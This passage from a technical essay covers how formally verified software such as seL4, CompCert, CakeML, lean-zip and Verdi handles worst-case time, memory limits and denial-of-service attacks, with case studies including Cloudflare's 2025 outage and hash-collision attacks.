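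One example is a loop that adds 4 to a register and stops when the register equals 256. The loop is guaranteed to stop within 64 passes only if the starting value is below 256 and divisible by 4. If the register started at 2, it would go from 254 to 258 and never equal 256. The tool therefore has to prove both conditions. It then uses induction to show that the register rises by exactly 4 on each pass and stays below 256 until the loop ends. For loops with small limits, the tool can instead model every pass explicitly, which worked for limits up to 128.

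In a longer 2017 follow-up, *High-Assurance Timing Analysis for a High-Assurance Real-Time OS*, Sewell, Kam and Heiser reported limits for all 69 bounded loops in seL4 3.1.0. They had to add 23 assertions to the source code and prove each one in Isabelle/HOL, like the rest of the kernel. One assertion is that every pass of the address lookup resolves at least one of the address's 32 bits, so the loop runs at most 32 times. The number of unresolved bits is a ranking function, and the correctness proof had already established that it decreases on each pass.

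The method depends on the source code obeying the rules of C. On two standard benchmark programs, the tool at first reported loops that run zero times because both main functions lacked a required return statement. The tool assumed that no such error could occur, so it concluded that the main functions never run. The kernel's correctness proof rules out such errors in seL4, but other code needs a separate check for them.

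Sewell and colleagues analysed the verified kernel, whereas the fast kernel of 2012 was a separate version without a complete proof. The verified kernel lacked most of the added preemption points, and its bounds were much higher:

| Analysis | Kernel | Correctness proof complete? | Computed worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | After the first fixes, open system | No | 1.63 ms |
| 2011 | After the first fixes, closed system | No | 0.39 ms |
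| 2012 | Redesigned | No | 0.33 ms |
| 2017 | Version 3.1.0, complex calls allowed | Yes | 11.9 ms |
| 2017 | Version 3.1.0, complex calls forbidden | Yes | 1.0 ms |

The 2011 figures are for a faster processor than the others, which slightly exaggerates the contrast with 2017, but most of the difference comes from the kernels.

Three operations that cancel messages had no acceptable limit, so Sewell and colleagues computed the 11.9-millisecond bound as if those operations already contained preemption points. The bound also assumes that no kernel object is larger than 64 kilobytes, because clearing a 16-megabyte object in one go would take far longer. The first program to run on the machine can ensure this by dividing the memory into small pieces. If it doesn't, the kernel remains functionally correct but may exceed the bound.

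They then made the clearing of memory interruptible and proved the change correct. The change added 62 lines of C code and removed 56. The proof changes came to about 20,000 lines and took nine weeks for an engineer who already knew the proof well. With this change, a system can create objects of any size while the bound stays at about 1 millisecond, as long as nobody is allowed to delete objects.

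### Losing the analysis and rebuilding it

A WCET bound applies to one binary on one processor model, so it doesn't carry over to later versions or other chips. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues, 2026) reports that seL4's analysis had become unusable by around 2017. The developers of the analysis tool, Chronos, had stopped maintaining it, and nobody had sound instruction timings for the newer Arm processors on which seL4 was running. The kernel changed a great deal in the following years, and its functional proofs were updated to match, but its real-time guarantee lapsed.

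In July 2026 Sillitoe and colleagues reported that they could again analyse a complete, current kernel. They chose the RISC-V architecture because it has an open specification and open processor designs, so anyone can inspect the hardware. The kernel was the recently verified variant that gives threads processor budgets. The work took Sillitoe, a recent graduate with no background in the field, five to six months, mostly spent extending the open-source tool Heptane. One analysis takes about three hours.

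Sillitoe and colleagues estimated about 21 million cycles for the worst system call, but the figure is so far of little use for judging the real kernel. They assumed 3 cycles for every instruction that doesn't use memory and 100 cycles for a load that misses both caches. They also limited every loop to 10 iterations and excluded no infeasible paths. They describe the figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and calculated it to show that the tool can handle the whole kernel.

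To replace the assumed instruction timings, they are analysing CVA6, a RISC-V processor. They simulate each of its units with random inputs and record the longest delay. They then use a model checker, a program that searches all possible behaviours of a design, to try to prove that the unit never takes longer. If it finds a counterexample, they raise the figure or correct the assumptions and try again. They expect to finish in the first quarter of 2027.

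For some loops, the bound will have to be a formula instead of a number, or the kernel will need more preemption points. For example, the new kernel keeps certain queues sorted by priority, and the time to insert an entry depends on how many entries the system's designer allows. The analysis also covers only a single core that executes instructions in order.

### From one task to a response time

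A WCET bound covers code that has the processor to itself. When several tasks share a processor, a task also has to wait while more urgent ones run. Its response time R, from arrival to completion, is the smallest solution of

R = C + Σ ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉ · Cⱼ

Here C is the task's own WCET, and the sum runs over all higher-priority tasks. Task j has WCET Cⱼ and period Tⱼ, the shortest time between two of its arrivals. The term ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉ is R/Tⱼ rounded up to a whole number, which is the largest number of times task j can arrive before R has passed. The equation assumes that all tasks run on one processor, that a higher-priority task always interrupts a lower-priority one, that tasks don't wait for each other, and that each task must finish before it next arrives.

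Take three tasks with costs and periods (1, 4), (2, 6) and (3, 12), the most urgent first. To find the response time of the third, start with its own cost, R = 3, and put each result back into the right-hand side:

- R = 3 gives 3 + 1·1 + 1·2 = 6.
- R = 6 gives 3 + 2·1 + 1·2 = 7.
- R = 7 gives 3 + 2·1 + 2·2 = 9.
- R = 9 gives 3 + 3·1 + 2·2 = 10.
- R = 10 gives 3 + 3·1 + 2·2 = 10.

The value no longer changes, so the third task finishes within 10 time units, before its next arrival at 12. If all three tasks arrive at time 0, the third runs from 3 to 4, from 5 to 6 and from 9 to 10.

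The calculation must also include time spent in the kernel. Sewell and colleagues list three sources: the task's own system calls, interruptions by other tasks, and delays while the kernel finishes an uninterruptible operation for another task. They consider the last the most worrying, because even the lowest-priority task can cause it. The longest such delay is added to C. In the example, a delay of 2 units raises the third task's response time to 12, which just meets its deadline. With a delay of 3, both the second and the third task can miss their deadlines. A hostile program could have used lazy scheduling to cause such delays for a control system running on the same machine.

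Every period in the equation is an assumption about how often work arrives. In a car or a pacemaker, designers can often enforce that assumption through the hardware. But if the most urgent task takes 1 unit of time to run and arrives once every unit, its share of the sum is at least R, so the right-hand side is always larger than R and the equation has no solution.

A public lookup service has no minimum time between requests. If handling a request takes at most 5,525 cycles, a processor running at 1 GHz can handle at least about 181,000 requests a second. If clients send valid requests faster than the processor can handle them, the queue keeps growing and response time has no bound, even though each request still takes at most 5,525 cycles to handle.

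## Memory limits and crashes in verified software

A queue that keeps growing also takes up memory, and when memory runs out the program usually has to stop. Most correctness proofs can't show whether this will happen, because they describe a machine with unlimited memory.

### Why proofs assume unlimited memory

A running program keeps its data mainly on the stack and the heap. The stack holds the local variables of every function that has started but not yet returned, so it grows with each nested call. The heap holds data that must outlive the function that created it, such as the records that the crashing version of the lookup service never discards.

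In a model with a memory limit, any call can overflow the stack and any allocation can fail, and the specification has to describe what the program does in each case. Stack use also can't be determined from C source code alone, because the compiler determines how many bytes of stack each function takes, and that number may change in the next version of the compiler. Most verifiers avoid both difficulties by assuming that every allocation succeeds.

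A theorem about such a model holds on a real machine as long as the machine has enough memory for the program. Without a bound on memory use, the program can run out, and the machine then does something that the model doesn't describe, so the theorem no longer applies. Usually the operating system stops the program, which makes it unavailable. On a small embedded processor without memory protection, the stack can instead grow over other data, and the program may keep running and give wrong answers.

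### CompCert preserves heap use but not stack use

The main theorem about CompCert, the verified C compiler, is that the compiled program behaves as the source program does. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009), by project leader Xavier Leroy, describes a memory model in which allocating and releasing memory never fail. Leroy considers the assumption about releasing memory easy to remove. The assumption about allocation is harder to remove because compilation changes how much memory a program needs.

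The compiled code makes exactly the same heap allocations and releases as the source program, but it can need more stack. A compiler tries to keep local variables in the processor's registers, and when there are too few registers it stores the remaining variables on the stack, which is called spilling. The PowerPC processor that CompCert first targeted has 32 integer registers. If a function uses 40 integers at once, the compiler has to spill at least 8 of them, which takes 32 bytes per call at 4 bytes each. If the function calls itself to a depth of 100,000, the compiled program needs 3.2 megabytes more stack than the source program.

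Compilation can turn a program that runs correctly within a given amount of stack into one that overflows it. Leroy writes that this significantly weakens the theorems he proved. It also means that a stack bound proved from the source code doesn't automatically hold for the compiled program. He compares this to execution time, which compilation doesn't preserve either.

Leroy suggested calculating the bound from the compiled code instead. If a program uses no recursion and no function pointers, as is common in critical embedded software, a tool can list all possible chains of calls and find the one that needs the most stack space. If that chain needs N bytes, the compiler theorem could then read "if the stack has at least N bytes, the compiled program behaves like the source program". He left the problem open for programs with recursion.

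### Stack bounds that survive compilation

In *End-to-End Verification of Stack-Space Bounds for C Programs* (2014), Carbonneaux, Hoffmann and colleagues at Yale showed how to prove the bound at the level of C. They modified CompCert to record each call and return as an event in the program's trace and proved, as part of its theorem, that compilation preserves the properties of these events that matter for stack use.

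A program's stack use depends on which functions are active at the same time and how many bytes each of them takes. The source code determines the first and the compiler determines the second, so a verifier can prove a bound that leaves the sizes unknown, and the compiler can fill them in.

Suppose the function main calls parse, which calls check. When both have returned, main calls find. Writing M(f) for the stack space of one call to f, the bound is

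M(main) + max(M(parse) + M(check), M(find))

If the compiler gives the four functions 32, 64, 16 and 48 bytes in that order, the program needs 32 + max(80, 48) = 112 bytes. Another compiler version would change the numbers but not the formula.

A verified analyser derives such formulas automatically for non-recursive functions. For recursive functions, a person has to prove the bound, using a version of Hoare's logic that tracks stack space. For example, a recursive binary search in a table of a million names halves the range with each call, so there are at most 21 nested calls, including a last one that finds the range empty. The bound is 21 · M(search), or about a kilobyte if each call takes 48 bytes.

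Carbonneaux and colleagues obtained stack bounds for the CertiKOS kernel, for parts of a benchmark suite for embedded systems and for some of CompCert's own test programs. Such bounds are particularly useful in kernels. For example, one variant of CertiKOS runs selected processes inside the kernel's own address space, where system calls are faster. Each of these processes gets a fixed region for its stack, which must be proved large enough for the whole run, according to Yale University's report. The CertiKOS project later developed Stack-Aware CompCert and proved that the compiled program needs no more stack than the source program.

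### CakeML's permission to stop early

CakeML is a verified compiler for a functional language in which programmers don't release memory themselves. A garbage collector finds data that the program can no longer reach and reuses the space. Programmers can write as if memory and the size of whole numbers were unlimited, although both are limited in the machine code.

The older compiler theorem stated openly that the machine code either does what the source program does or stops early with an out-of-memory error, after producing some initial part of the correct output. *Do You Have Space for Dessert?* (Gómez-Londoño, Åman Pohjola and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the effect with a program that prints the letter y forever. This liveness property can be proved for the source code, but it doesn't follow that the machine code has it. The theorem guarantees only the safety property that whatever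 the machine code prints consists of y's.

CakeML's older compiler correctness theorem allows a compiled program to stop with an out-of-memory error after producing only part of its output. Even a compiler that translated every program into one that stops immediately with this error would satisfy the theorem, because empty output is a prefix of any output. The real CakeML compiler doesn't do this, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

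The newer theorem adds the premise that the program is "safe for space" within given stack and heap limits. If it is, the machine code does exactly what the source program does, with no early exit, so the source program's liveness properties also hold for the machine code.

To show that a program is safe for space, the user reasons about a cost model that counts only live data, the data that the program can still reach. The program that prints y for ever allocates a new string on every pass, but the old strings become garbage, so its live data doesn't grow. Gómez-Londoño and colleagues proved that 56 words of stack and 89 words of heap are enough for it, which is 1,160 bytes at 8 bytes a word.

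The cost model applies to an intermediate form of the program, which the compiler produces after most of its optimisations. One example is a function that reverses a list by reversing the rest of the list and then attaching the first element at the end. In the source code, each element seems to need its own place on the stack until the recursion finishes. The compiler rewrites the function as a loop, and the cost model was used to prove that the loop needs only a constant amount of stack. The drawback is that users have to read the compiler's intermediate code and can't in general reuse a proof about one module in another program.

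Most of the example proofs also took 8 to 12 person-days each, for programs of at most about 20 lines, and the proof scripts often ran to 1,000 lines or more. *A flat reachability-based measure for CakeML's cost semantics* (Gomez-Londoño and Myreen, 2021) proposed a different way of measuring live data, designed to make these proofs much simpler. When a program's input comes from strangers, the memory bound still usually depends on that input. For example, a CakeML program that sums a list needs more heap as the numbers in the list get longer.

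### Space credits

Another method treats memory as a budget. It uses separation logic, an extension of Hoare's logic in which an assertion describes the part of memory that a piece of code owns. A space credit is an imaginary token that gives its owner the right to allocate one word. The rule for allocation is

{n credits} x := alloc(n) {x points to a new block of n words}

Allocating a block of n words uses n credits, and releasing the block returns them. No rule creates new credits, so the unspent credits and the allocated words always add up to the number of credits at the start. A program proved correct with S starting credits can therefore never have more than S words allocated at once.

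Suppose a verifier tries this on the crashing version of the lookup service. A one-kilobyte record takes 128 words, so each request uses 128 credits, which the service never gets back because it keeps the record. The main loop needs an invariant such as "the service still has c credits", but each pass lowers the number by 128, so no finite budget works. The verifier can find the bug from where the proof fails. If the service keeps only the latest 1,000 records and releases the oldest before storing a new one, a budget of 128,000 words, about a megabyte, is enough for its records however long it runs.

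In a garbage-collected language, the program does not free memory itself, so the verifier must show that nothing still points to a block before recovering that block's credits.

Yale University's report contains a logic that does the same bookkeeping for a different resource, passes through a loop. Each pass consumes one token, so a program with a finite supply must stop. The tokens are therefore a ranking function that the program's threads can divide among themselves.

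Tools can find some memory bounds automatically. Campbell's *Amortised Memory Analysis using the Depth of Data Structures* builds on a method by Hofmann and Jost that assigns imaginary free space to each data structure in proportion to its size. The total for the input is an upper bound on the memory the program needs. Campbell adapts the method to the stack, where depth is the better measure. A function that walks down a balanced tree with a million entries needs only about 20 nested calls. Niu and Hoffmann's *Automatic Space Bound Analysis for Functional Programs with Garbage Collection* derives heap bounds, assuming that the garbage collector frees every block as soon as it becomes unreachable. Real collectors wait longer, so a real program may need more memory than the bound.

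### seL4's kernel without a heap

A kernel's memory use depends on what all the programs on the machine request. Each thread needs a record in the kernel, and each address space needs tables that map its addresses to physical memory. Most kernels allocate this space from their own heap, so one program that keeps creating threads can exhaust the heap for every program.

seL4 has no kernel heap. At start-up, the kernel reserves a fixed amount of memory for its own code, data and stack, and hands the rest to the first user program. A program that wants a new thread has to name a piece of memory that it controls, and the kernel turns that piece into the thread's record. If the piece is too small, the kernel returns an error to that program and nobody else notices. Suppose a thread record takes a kilobyte and the lookup service controls one megabyte. Then the service can create at most 1,024 threads,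 even if an attacker takes it over completely.

The abstract specification includes the failed request as an ordinary result, so the correctness proof covers it. The proof doesn't need to assume that allocation succeeds, because the kernel never allocates memory on its own. On seL4, the crashing version of the lookup service would still use up its share of memory and crash, but the programs running alongside it would keep their shares.

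### What 105 million test runs found in lean-zip

lean-zip, the compression program with a proof that decompression undoes compression, shows what can happen at the edge of a proof. It is a version of zlib, a very widely used compression library, and ten AI agents wrote both the code and the proofs on their own.

In April 2026, the researcher behind kirancodes.me set another agent, running Claude, to look for bugs in it. The researcher first removed the theorems and documentation, because an agent that knew of the proofs might give up early. The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, running the program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. Sixteen fuzzers completed 105,823,818 runs in about 19 hours. The agent also wrote 48 hostile files by hand, modelled on known weaknesses of zlib.

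None of this turned up a memory error, such as a write outside an allocated block, in the Lean application code. This is weaker evidence for the proofs than it sounds, because Lean is designed to prevent such errors in any ordinary program, proved or not. The part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives had no theorems, and its own code had no memory errors either.

That archive reader did have a different fault. A ZIP file states the compressed size of each file inside it, and the reader allocated that much memory without comparing the number with the length of the actual file. The agent produced a 156-byte file that gave a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and lean-zip stopped with an out-of-memory error when it tried to allocate that much. The standard unzip program checks the number first.

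An even larger number in the same field exposed a fault in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program runs on and that is assumed correct in every Lean proof. To allocate an array of n bytes, the runtime added 24 bytes for a header. If n is 2^64 − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum is 2^64 + 23, which wraps round to 23. The runtime then allocated 23 bytes and read the file into them as if there were room for 2^64 − 1, so bytes from the file could overwrite neighbouring memory. Every version of Lean 4 up to that time had this fault, and a fix was pending when the post appeared.

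A proof that the archive reader never requests more bytes than the file contains would exclude the crash, and it wouldn't need a model with finite memory. Nobody had stated that theorem. No theorem about lean-zip could exclude the overflow, because it occurs below the level that the logic describes.

### Decompression bombs

The proved part of lean-zip has a memory problem of its own. In April its main theorem stated that, for any data shorter than 2^30 bytes (one gigabyte) and any compression level,

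decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

By June 2026 Lean's developers were presenting a version in which the decompressor takes an extra argument, a maximum output size. For any data no longer than the limit,

decompress(compress(data, level), limit) = data

Such a limit is the usual defence against a decompression bomb, a small file that expands until it fills the memory of the machine that opens it. DEFLATE, the compression method in zlib and most ZIP files, replaces repeated passages with instructions of the form "go back D bytes and copy L bytes from there", where L is at most 258. The shortest possible instruction takes two bits, one for the length and one for the distance, so one byte can hold four instructions and produce at most 4 × 258 = 1,032 bytes of output. A 16-megabyte upload that encodes a long run of zeros therefore expands to about 16 gigabytes, which is all the memory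 of the machine in the earlier example of the crashing lookup service.

A compressed file of about a megabyte can expand to nearly a gigabyte of zeros. Because the file is valid, a decompressor that refused to expand it could be incorrect under the April theorem. Sixteen simultaneous requests to decompress such files would fill the machine's memory, even though every result would be correct.

The June theorem lets the caller choose a limit, but it doesn't prove that the decompressor enforces it. It covers only data that fits within the limit, so a decompressor that ignored the limit would satisfy the theorem too. It also covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, and an attacker can use any tool to make a file. A server needs a further theorem that the output never exceeds the limit, whatever the input.

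Even that would constrain only the result. A program could still expand the whole file in memory before returning an error that it is too long, and might run out of memory first. The specification has to bound memory use throughout the run. Such a bound is possible for DEFLATE because no instruction refers back more than 32 kilobytes in the output. A program that passes its output on as it goes needs to keep only the last 32 kilobytes and some small tables, whatever the size of the file.

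### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

lean-zip is a single case, but an earlier study found much the same pattern. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs. Besides IronFleet, they studied Verdi, which also runs copies of a program on several servers, and Chapar, a key-value store with several copies. They found 16 bugs.

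| System | Specification | Verification tools | Code and runtime around the proof | Proved protocols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The lack of protocol bugs is impressive, since distributed protocols are hard to implement and Fonseca and colleagues found many such bugs in mature unverified systems. All 11 bugs in the code and runtime around the proofs affected running servers, and nine of them made servers crash or hang. For example, a Verdi server crashed if a client's request arrived in two pieces, which can happen on a normal network. In Chapar, one lost packet could leave a server waiting forever for an update that would never be resent.

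Three of the nine bugs concerned resource limits, all in Verdi. Each appeared when a server that had been offline came back and asked for the operations it had missed.

If the server had missed about 200 requests, the leader packed them into one network packet larger than the server's receive buffer. The server got a truncated message, failed to decode it and crashed. The developers fixed this by enlarging the buffer to the maximum packet size.

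At about 2,500 missed requests, the packet exceeded the maximum size that the network protocol, UDP, can carry. The leader failed to send it, mishandled the error, and stopped responding to clients. A server recovering from a crash could therefore disable a healthy one. The developers improved the error handling, but the leader still couldn't send that much data.

When a returning server had missed more than 500,000 requests, the leader crashed with a stack overflow before sending it anything. Rocq had generated the function that builds the list of missing entries from verified code. The function puts each entry in front of the result of a call to itself, so every call stays on the stack until the last one finishes. With the common stack limit of 8 megabytes and 16 bytes for each waiting call, the stack would be full after about 524,000 entries. The function is correct for lists of any length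 in Rocq's logic, which does not model a stack. The returning server could crash one leader after another until the whole group was down, even though the group keeps several copies to survive crashes.

Running out of a resource also produced wrong answers. When a Verdi server restarted, it tried to open the file containing its saved state. If the operating system refused because too many files were open or it was short of memory, the server treated the file as missing and started without it. It then answered clients as if the earlier operations had never happened. In Chapar, a message too large for a packet left a fragment behind in a library's buffer. The next message could combine with this fragment, causing servers to store data that no client had sent.

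IronFleet had no bugs of these kinds, and it also had the least unproved code. Its liveness proof assumes that the machines never run out of memory, but its developers did prove that every message fits into a packet. They did this by limiting the size of the program's state.

Fonseca and colleagues also built a testing toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. Among the bugs in the code around the proofs, it misses only the stack overflow, because stack use doesn't appear in any interface that a tester can check. The sample is small, all three systems were research prototypes, and Verdi and Chapar didn't set out to prove liveness. Still, MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, recommends that specifications cover resource use and that developers test what happens when resources run out.

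### Memory-safe programs still stop

Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Lean prevent a program from reading or writing outside the memory it owns. The compiler rules out many of these errors, and the program checks for others as it runs, such as an index outside an array's bounds. When a check fails, the program can't continue safely, so in Rust it "panics", which normally ends the current thread.

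In C, the same mistake might let an attacker overwrite data and take control of the machine, so stopping the program is much better. But stopping turns a threat to correctness into a threat to availability, because anyone who finds an input that makes the check fail can stop the service whenever they like.

On 18 November 2025, a large outage at Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for many sites, followed this course without any attacker. Cloudflare uses a file of "features" to help tell bots from people. Cloudflare (2025) reported the same day that a change to database permissions had made a query return duplicate entries, which doubled the file's size. The company's systems then distributed the file to every machine in the network.

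The new file exceeded the size limit in the software that read it. The limit was sensible, since bounded input keeps memory use bounded. Willison (2025) quotes the resulting error message, which shows that the program panicked when it called `Result::unwrap()` on an error. In Rust, an operation that may fail returns either a value or an error, and `unwrap` extracts the value, assuming there is no error. The check worked as designed and no memory was corrupted, but visitors to Cloudflare's customers' sites saw error pages.

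Converge Digest reports a limit of 200 features. Traffic began to fail at 11:20 UTC and was flowing again for most services by 14:30, after Cloudflare distributed an earlier version of the file. Full recovery took until 17:06. By 14:30, the disruption had already lasted more than four times as long as a 99.9 per cent monthly uptime guarantee allows. The failures also triggered debugging processes that used up processor time and slowed other systems.

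Verifiers for Rust, such as Verus, can prove that a program never calls `unwrap` on an error or uses an index outside an array. They usually assume that memory allocation succeeds, although a Rust program that runs out of memory normally aborts. For Cloudflare's code, such a proof would have had to assume that the file has at most 200 features. That was true until someone changed the permissions on a database that the proof would not have covered.

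A better specification would also cover the oversized file, requiring the program to reject it and keep the previous one. Proving this takes no assumption about the database, and traffic would have kept flowing on slightly old data. Instead, Cloudflare's engineers restored the previous file by hand. Cloudflare has since built Snapstone, which it says releases configuration changes in stages, watches for problems and automatically restores the earlier version if it finds any.

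## Bounding the work one request can cause

The oversized file at Cloudflare stopped a program at once. Other inputs are valid and of ordinary size but keep a correct program busy for minutes or hours. In an algorithmic complexity attack, the attacker sends inputs like these, chosen to trigger the worst case of a server algorithm that is fast on almost everything else.

### Keys that collide

The lookup service might keep its names in a hash table. A hash function turns each name into a number that selects one of many buckets, and each bucket holds a list, or chain, of the entries assigned to it. To insert a name, the service compares it with every name already in its bucket's chain to check for duplicates. With about as many buckets as names, a chain usually holds about one entry, so inserting 100,000 names takes roughly 100,000 comparisons.

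If all 100,000 names land in one bucket, each insertion has to compare the new name with all the earlier ones, for a total of 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 99,999 = 4,999,950,000 comparisons. The service still returns the right number for every name, so the lookup theorem holds during the attack. A refinement proof whose relation is "the hash table contains exactly the pairs in T" also holds.

Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, showed how little computation an attacker needs to find such names. They attacked the hash tables built into Perl, a scripting language. Perl's hash function updates an internal number after reading each character of a string. Crosby and Wallach searched the eight-letter strings for ones that return this number to its starting value. Joining such strings in any order gives another string with the same hash. In 30 minutes on a 450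 MHz processor they found 46, which can be joined in threes to make 46³ = 97,336 colliding strings of 24 letters.

Inserting about 90,000 of these strings took Perl 6,506 seconds, nearly two hours. A version of Perl with a different hash function handled the same strings in under 2 seconds. The attack is about 2 megabytes of text, and doubling the number of strings would quadruple the server's work.

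They also attacked Bro, a program that watches network traffic for intruders. Colliding packets cut its speed from about 1,200 packets a second to 24. An attacker sending only 16 kilobits a second, less than a dial-up modem can carry, made Bro drop 71 per cent of its traffic. The effect was smaller in Squid, a program that stores copies of web pages, where colliding addresses added only about 1.7 milliseconds to each request.

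### Hiding the hash function

The attack works only if the attacker knows the hash function. Crosby and Wallach therefore recommended choosing the function at random, with a secret key, each time the program starts. In one construction by Carter and Wegman, the key is a list of random numbers. The function multiplies each piece of the input by its own number from the list, adds the products and another random constant, and takes the remainder after division by a large prime.

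Functions of this type are called universal because they limit the chance of a collision for each pair of different inputs. Suppose the limit is 1 in 100,000. The 100,000 names form 4,999,950,000 pairs, so on average at most about 50,000 pairs collide, and inserting all the names takes about 50,000 comparisons, compared with 5 billion in the attack.

This guarantee is probabilistic because some keys still put many names in one bucket, though the program is very unlikely to pick such a key. It also assumes that the attacker chose the names without learning anything about the key. A client that can time the server's answers may be able to work out which names collide, so the hash function has to resist such probing.

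A red-black tree, a common kind of balanced search tree, holds 100,000 names in at most 33 levels, so no sequence of insertions can make a lookup take more than 33 comparisons. Designers still often prefer hash tables, because a typical hash table lookup takes only one or two comparisons.

### Patterns that backtrack

Programs often search text with regular expressions, or regexes, which are patterns such as `a*b`, which matches any number of a's followed by a b. Many regex engines use backtracking. If one way to match the pattern fails, they return to the last choice and try the next option.

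A simple backtracking regular expression engine that runs the pattern `(a|a)*b` on a string of 30 a's with no b tries 2^30 ways to match the a's, about a billion, before it reports that there is no match. The number is so large because each a can match either side of the bar. Barrière and Pit-Claudel call such exponential blow-ups a frequent source of denial-of-service vulnerabilities in JavaScript applications (*Linear Matching of JavaScript Regular Expressions*, 2023).

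Quadratic growth can also take a service down. On 20 July 2016, the programming site Stack Overflow was offline for 34 minutes because a user's post contained about 20,000 spaces in a row. The site used a regex to strip spaces from the ends of lines. Starting at the first space, the regex engine read all 20,000 and failed to match because another character followed them. It then started again at the second space, and so on, for about 200 million checks in total. The post appeared on the home page, which the site's load balancer requested to test whether each web server was working. The servers answered too slowly, so the load balancer stopped sending them visitors.

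A proof that a program terminates does not limit how long it runs. *A Coq Mechanization of JavaScript Regular Expression Semantics* (De Santo, Barrière and Pit-Claudel, 2024) proves that matching under the official JavaScript rules always terminates. But a plain backtracking engine matching the pattern `(a|a)*b` against a string of 60 a's would take about 36 years to finish at a billion attempts per second.

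### Spending a credit for each step

To bound the work a request can cause, verifiers have to include the amount of work in the theorem. One way is to use time credits in separation logic. They work like the space credits that permit memory use, except that each one permits one step of work and can't be recovered once used.

*A Separation Logic for Parallel Time Complexity with Work and Span Credits* (Moine, Westrick and Tassarotti, 2026) describes a current version called Parcas. The verifier adds an operation called tick to the program at each point where work should be counted. Tick does nothing when the program runs, but the proof must use up one credit for each tick. Credits can be split, so n + m credits can be divided into n and m. Moine and colleagues proved in Rocq that if a program has a proof starting from w work credits, then no run of it executes more than w ticks.

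Here is such a proof for one chain of the hash table. The function find(k, chain) returns "absent" if the chain is empty. Otherwise it ticks and compares k with the first name. If they are equal, it returns the number stored there, and if not, it calls itself on the rest of the chain. The claim is

{the chain has n entries, and n credits} find(k, chain) {the result is the number stored under k, or "absent" if there is none}

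The proof is by induction on n:

- If n = 0, find returns at once and needs no credits.
- Suppose the claim holds for chains of n entries, and take a chain of n + 1 entries with n + 1 credits. Split off one credit and spend it on the tick. If the names match, find returns and the other credits go unused. If not, the rest of the chain has n entries and n credits remain, which is what the recursive call needs.

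Inserting a name into a chain of n entries calls find first and so needs n credits. A sequence of 100,000 insertions therefore needs 4,999,950,000 credits to cover the case where every name lands in one chain. To prove a limit of 100 credits per lookup, a verifier would need the invariant that no chain has more than 100 entries. Insertion can break that invariant, so the proof would fail, revealing the attack before anyone sends a packet.

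Even with a secret key, an ordinary credit proof has to include enough credits for the long chain, because some key produces it. Proving that the average amount of work is low takes a logic that also handles probability.

Moine and colleagues also count span, the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. If two tasks of 1,000 ticks each run in parallel, the work is 2,000 but the span is 1,000. The two tasks must split the work credits, but each gets its own copy of the span credits, which only that task may use. With w ticks of work, a span of s and p processors, a suitable scheduler finishes in time proportional to the larger of w/p and s. Extra processors can't shorten the search of a single chain, because each comparison must happen after the one before it.

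### Bounds that a tool can find

A tool can sometimes find the number of credits by itself. Automatic amortised resource analysis, which Hofmann and Jost used for memory, assigns credits to the elements of a data structure as part of its type. A typical function that appends list x to list y traverses x and ticks once per element. If each element of the result is to carry p credits, each element of x must carry at least p + 1. The tool collects such inequalities from the whole program, and a linear-programming solver finds the solution that uses the fewest credits.

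For a program that appends x to y and then appends the result to a third list z, the solver finds that each element of x needs 2 credits and each element of y needs 1. The bound of 2|x| + |y| is exact because the program walks along x twice and along y once. The method works well when the amount of work follows from sizes. It can't find a low bound for the hash table, because the work there depends on which names collide.

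An amortised bound covers a whole sequence of operations. The standard example is an array that doubles its capacity when it is full. Each insertion brings 3 credits, one to write the new element and two to save for the next doubling, when every element must be copied. Any n insertions therefore take at most 3n steps, whatever the inputs. But if the array is full at 1,048,576 elements, the client that sends the next insertion has to wait while they are all copied.

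Hash tables also grow this way, and collisions make the pause much worse. Crosby and Wallach found that Bro took 20 minutes to move 64,000 colliding entries into a larger table because it rechecked each one for duplicates. A service with a deadline needs to limit the work each request can cause or move only a few entries at a time.

### Linear-time matching

The usual way to avoid backtracking in regex matching is to follow all possible matches at once. PikeVM, which many engines use, translates the pattern into a list of instructions and reads the text one character at a time, keeping a set of "threads" that are each at some instruction. If a thread reaches an instruction that another thread has already visited at the same character, PikeVM drops the later thread, because both would find the same matches from there. The pattern alone therefore limits the work per character, and the total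 work is linear in the length of the text.

Barrière, Deng and Pit-Claudel (2025), in *Formal Verification for JavaScript Regular Expressions*, gave the first full proof that PikeVM finds the right match, as defined by the JavaScript standard, for a subset of JavaScript's patterns. The theorem is one of partial correctness, meaning that any result PikeVM returns is right, but not that it always returns one. People use PikeVM because it finishes in a linear number of steps, and the paper leaves the proof of that to future work. The proof covers the algorithm, not an efficient implementation of it.

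Other recent work verifies that results are correct but supports claims about speed in different ways. *Verified and Efficient Matching of Regular Expressions with Lookaround* (Chattopadhyay, Li and Mamouras, 2025) formalises a linear-time algorithm for patterns that can also test the surrounding text, and supports its running-time analysis with experiments. *Formally Verified Linear-Time Invertible Lexing* (Chassot and Kunčak, 2025) presents ZipLex, a verified lexer (a program that divides text into units such as words and numbers).

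Lexers usually look for the longest token at each position. If the only token patterns are `a` and `a*b`, and the text consists only of a's, a simple lexer reads to the end of the text before accepting each a. The standard tool flex and the verified lexer Coqlex both took quadratic time on this example. ZipLex avoids the repeated reading by storing earlier results in a table, and its measured time was linear.

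Chassot and Kunčak proved that the stored results are always right. They argue that the method runs in linear time because it is equivalent to one Reps published earlier. The argument also depends on a hash table, which they claim is efficient "provided that hash collisions remain reasonable". A proof of the time bound would again have to deal with colliding keys.

A correct bound can also cover less than the user asks for. The linear time advertised for regex engines usually covers finding only one match. The post *yes, all longest regex matches in linear time is possible*, by the developer of the RE# engine, explains that finding every match can take quadratic time even in these engines. On the pattern `.*a|b` and a text of n b's, the engine reads to the end of the text looking for an a, matches one b, and starts again at the next character.

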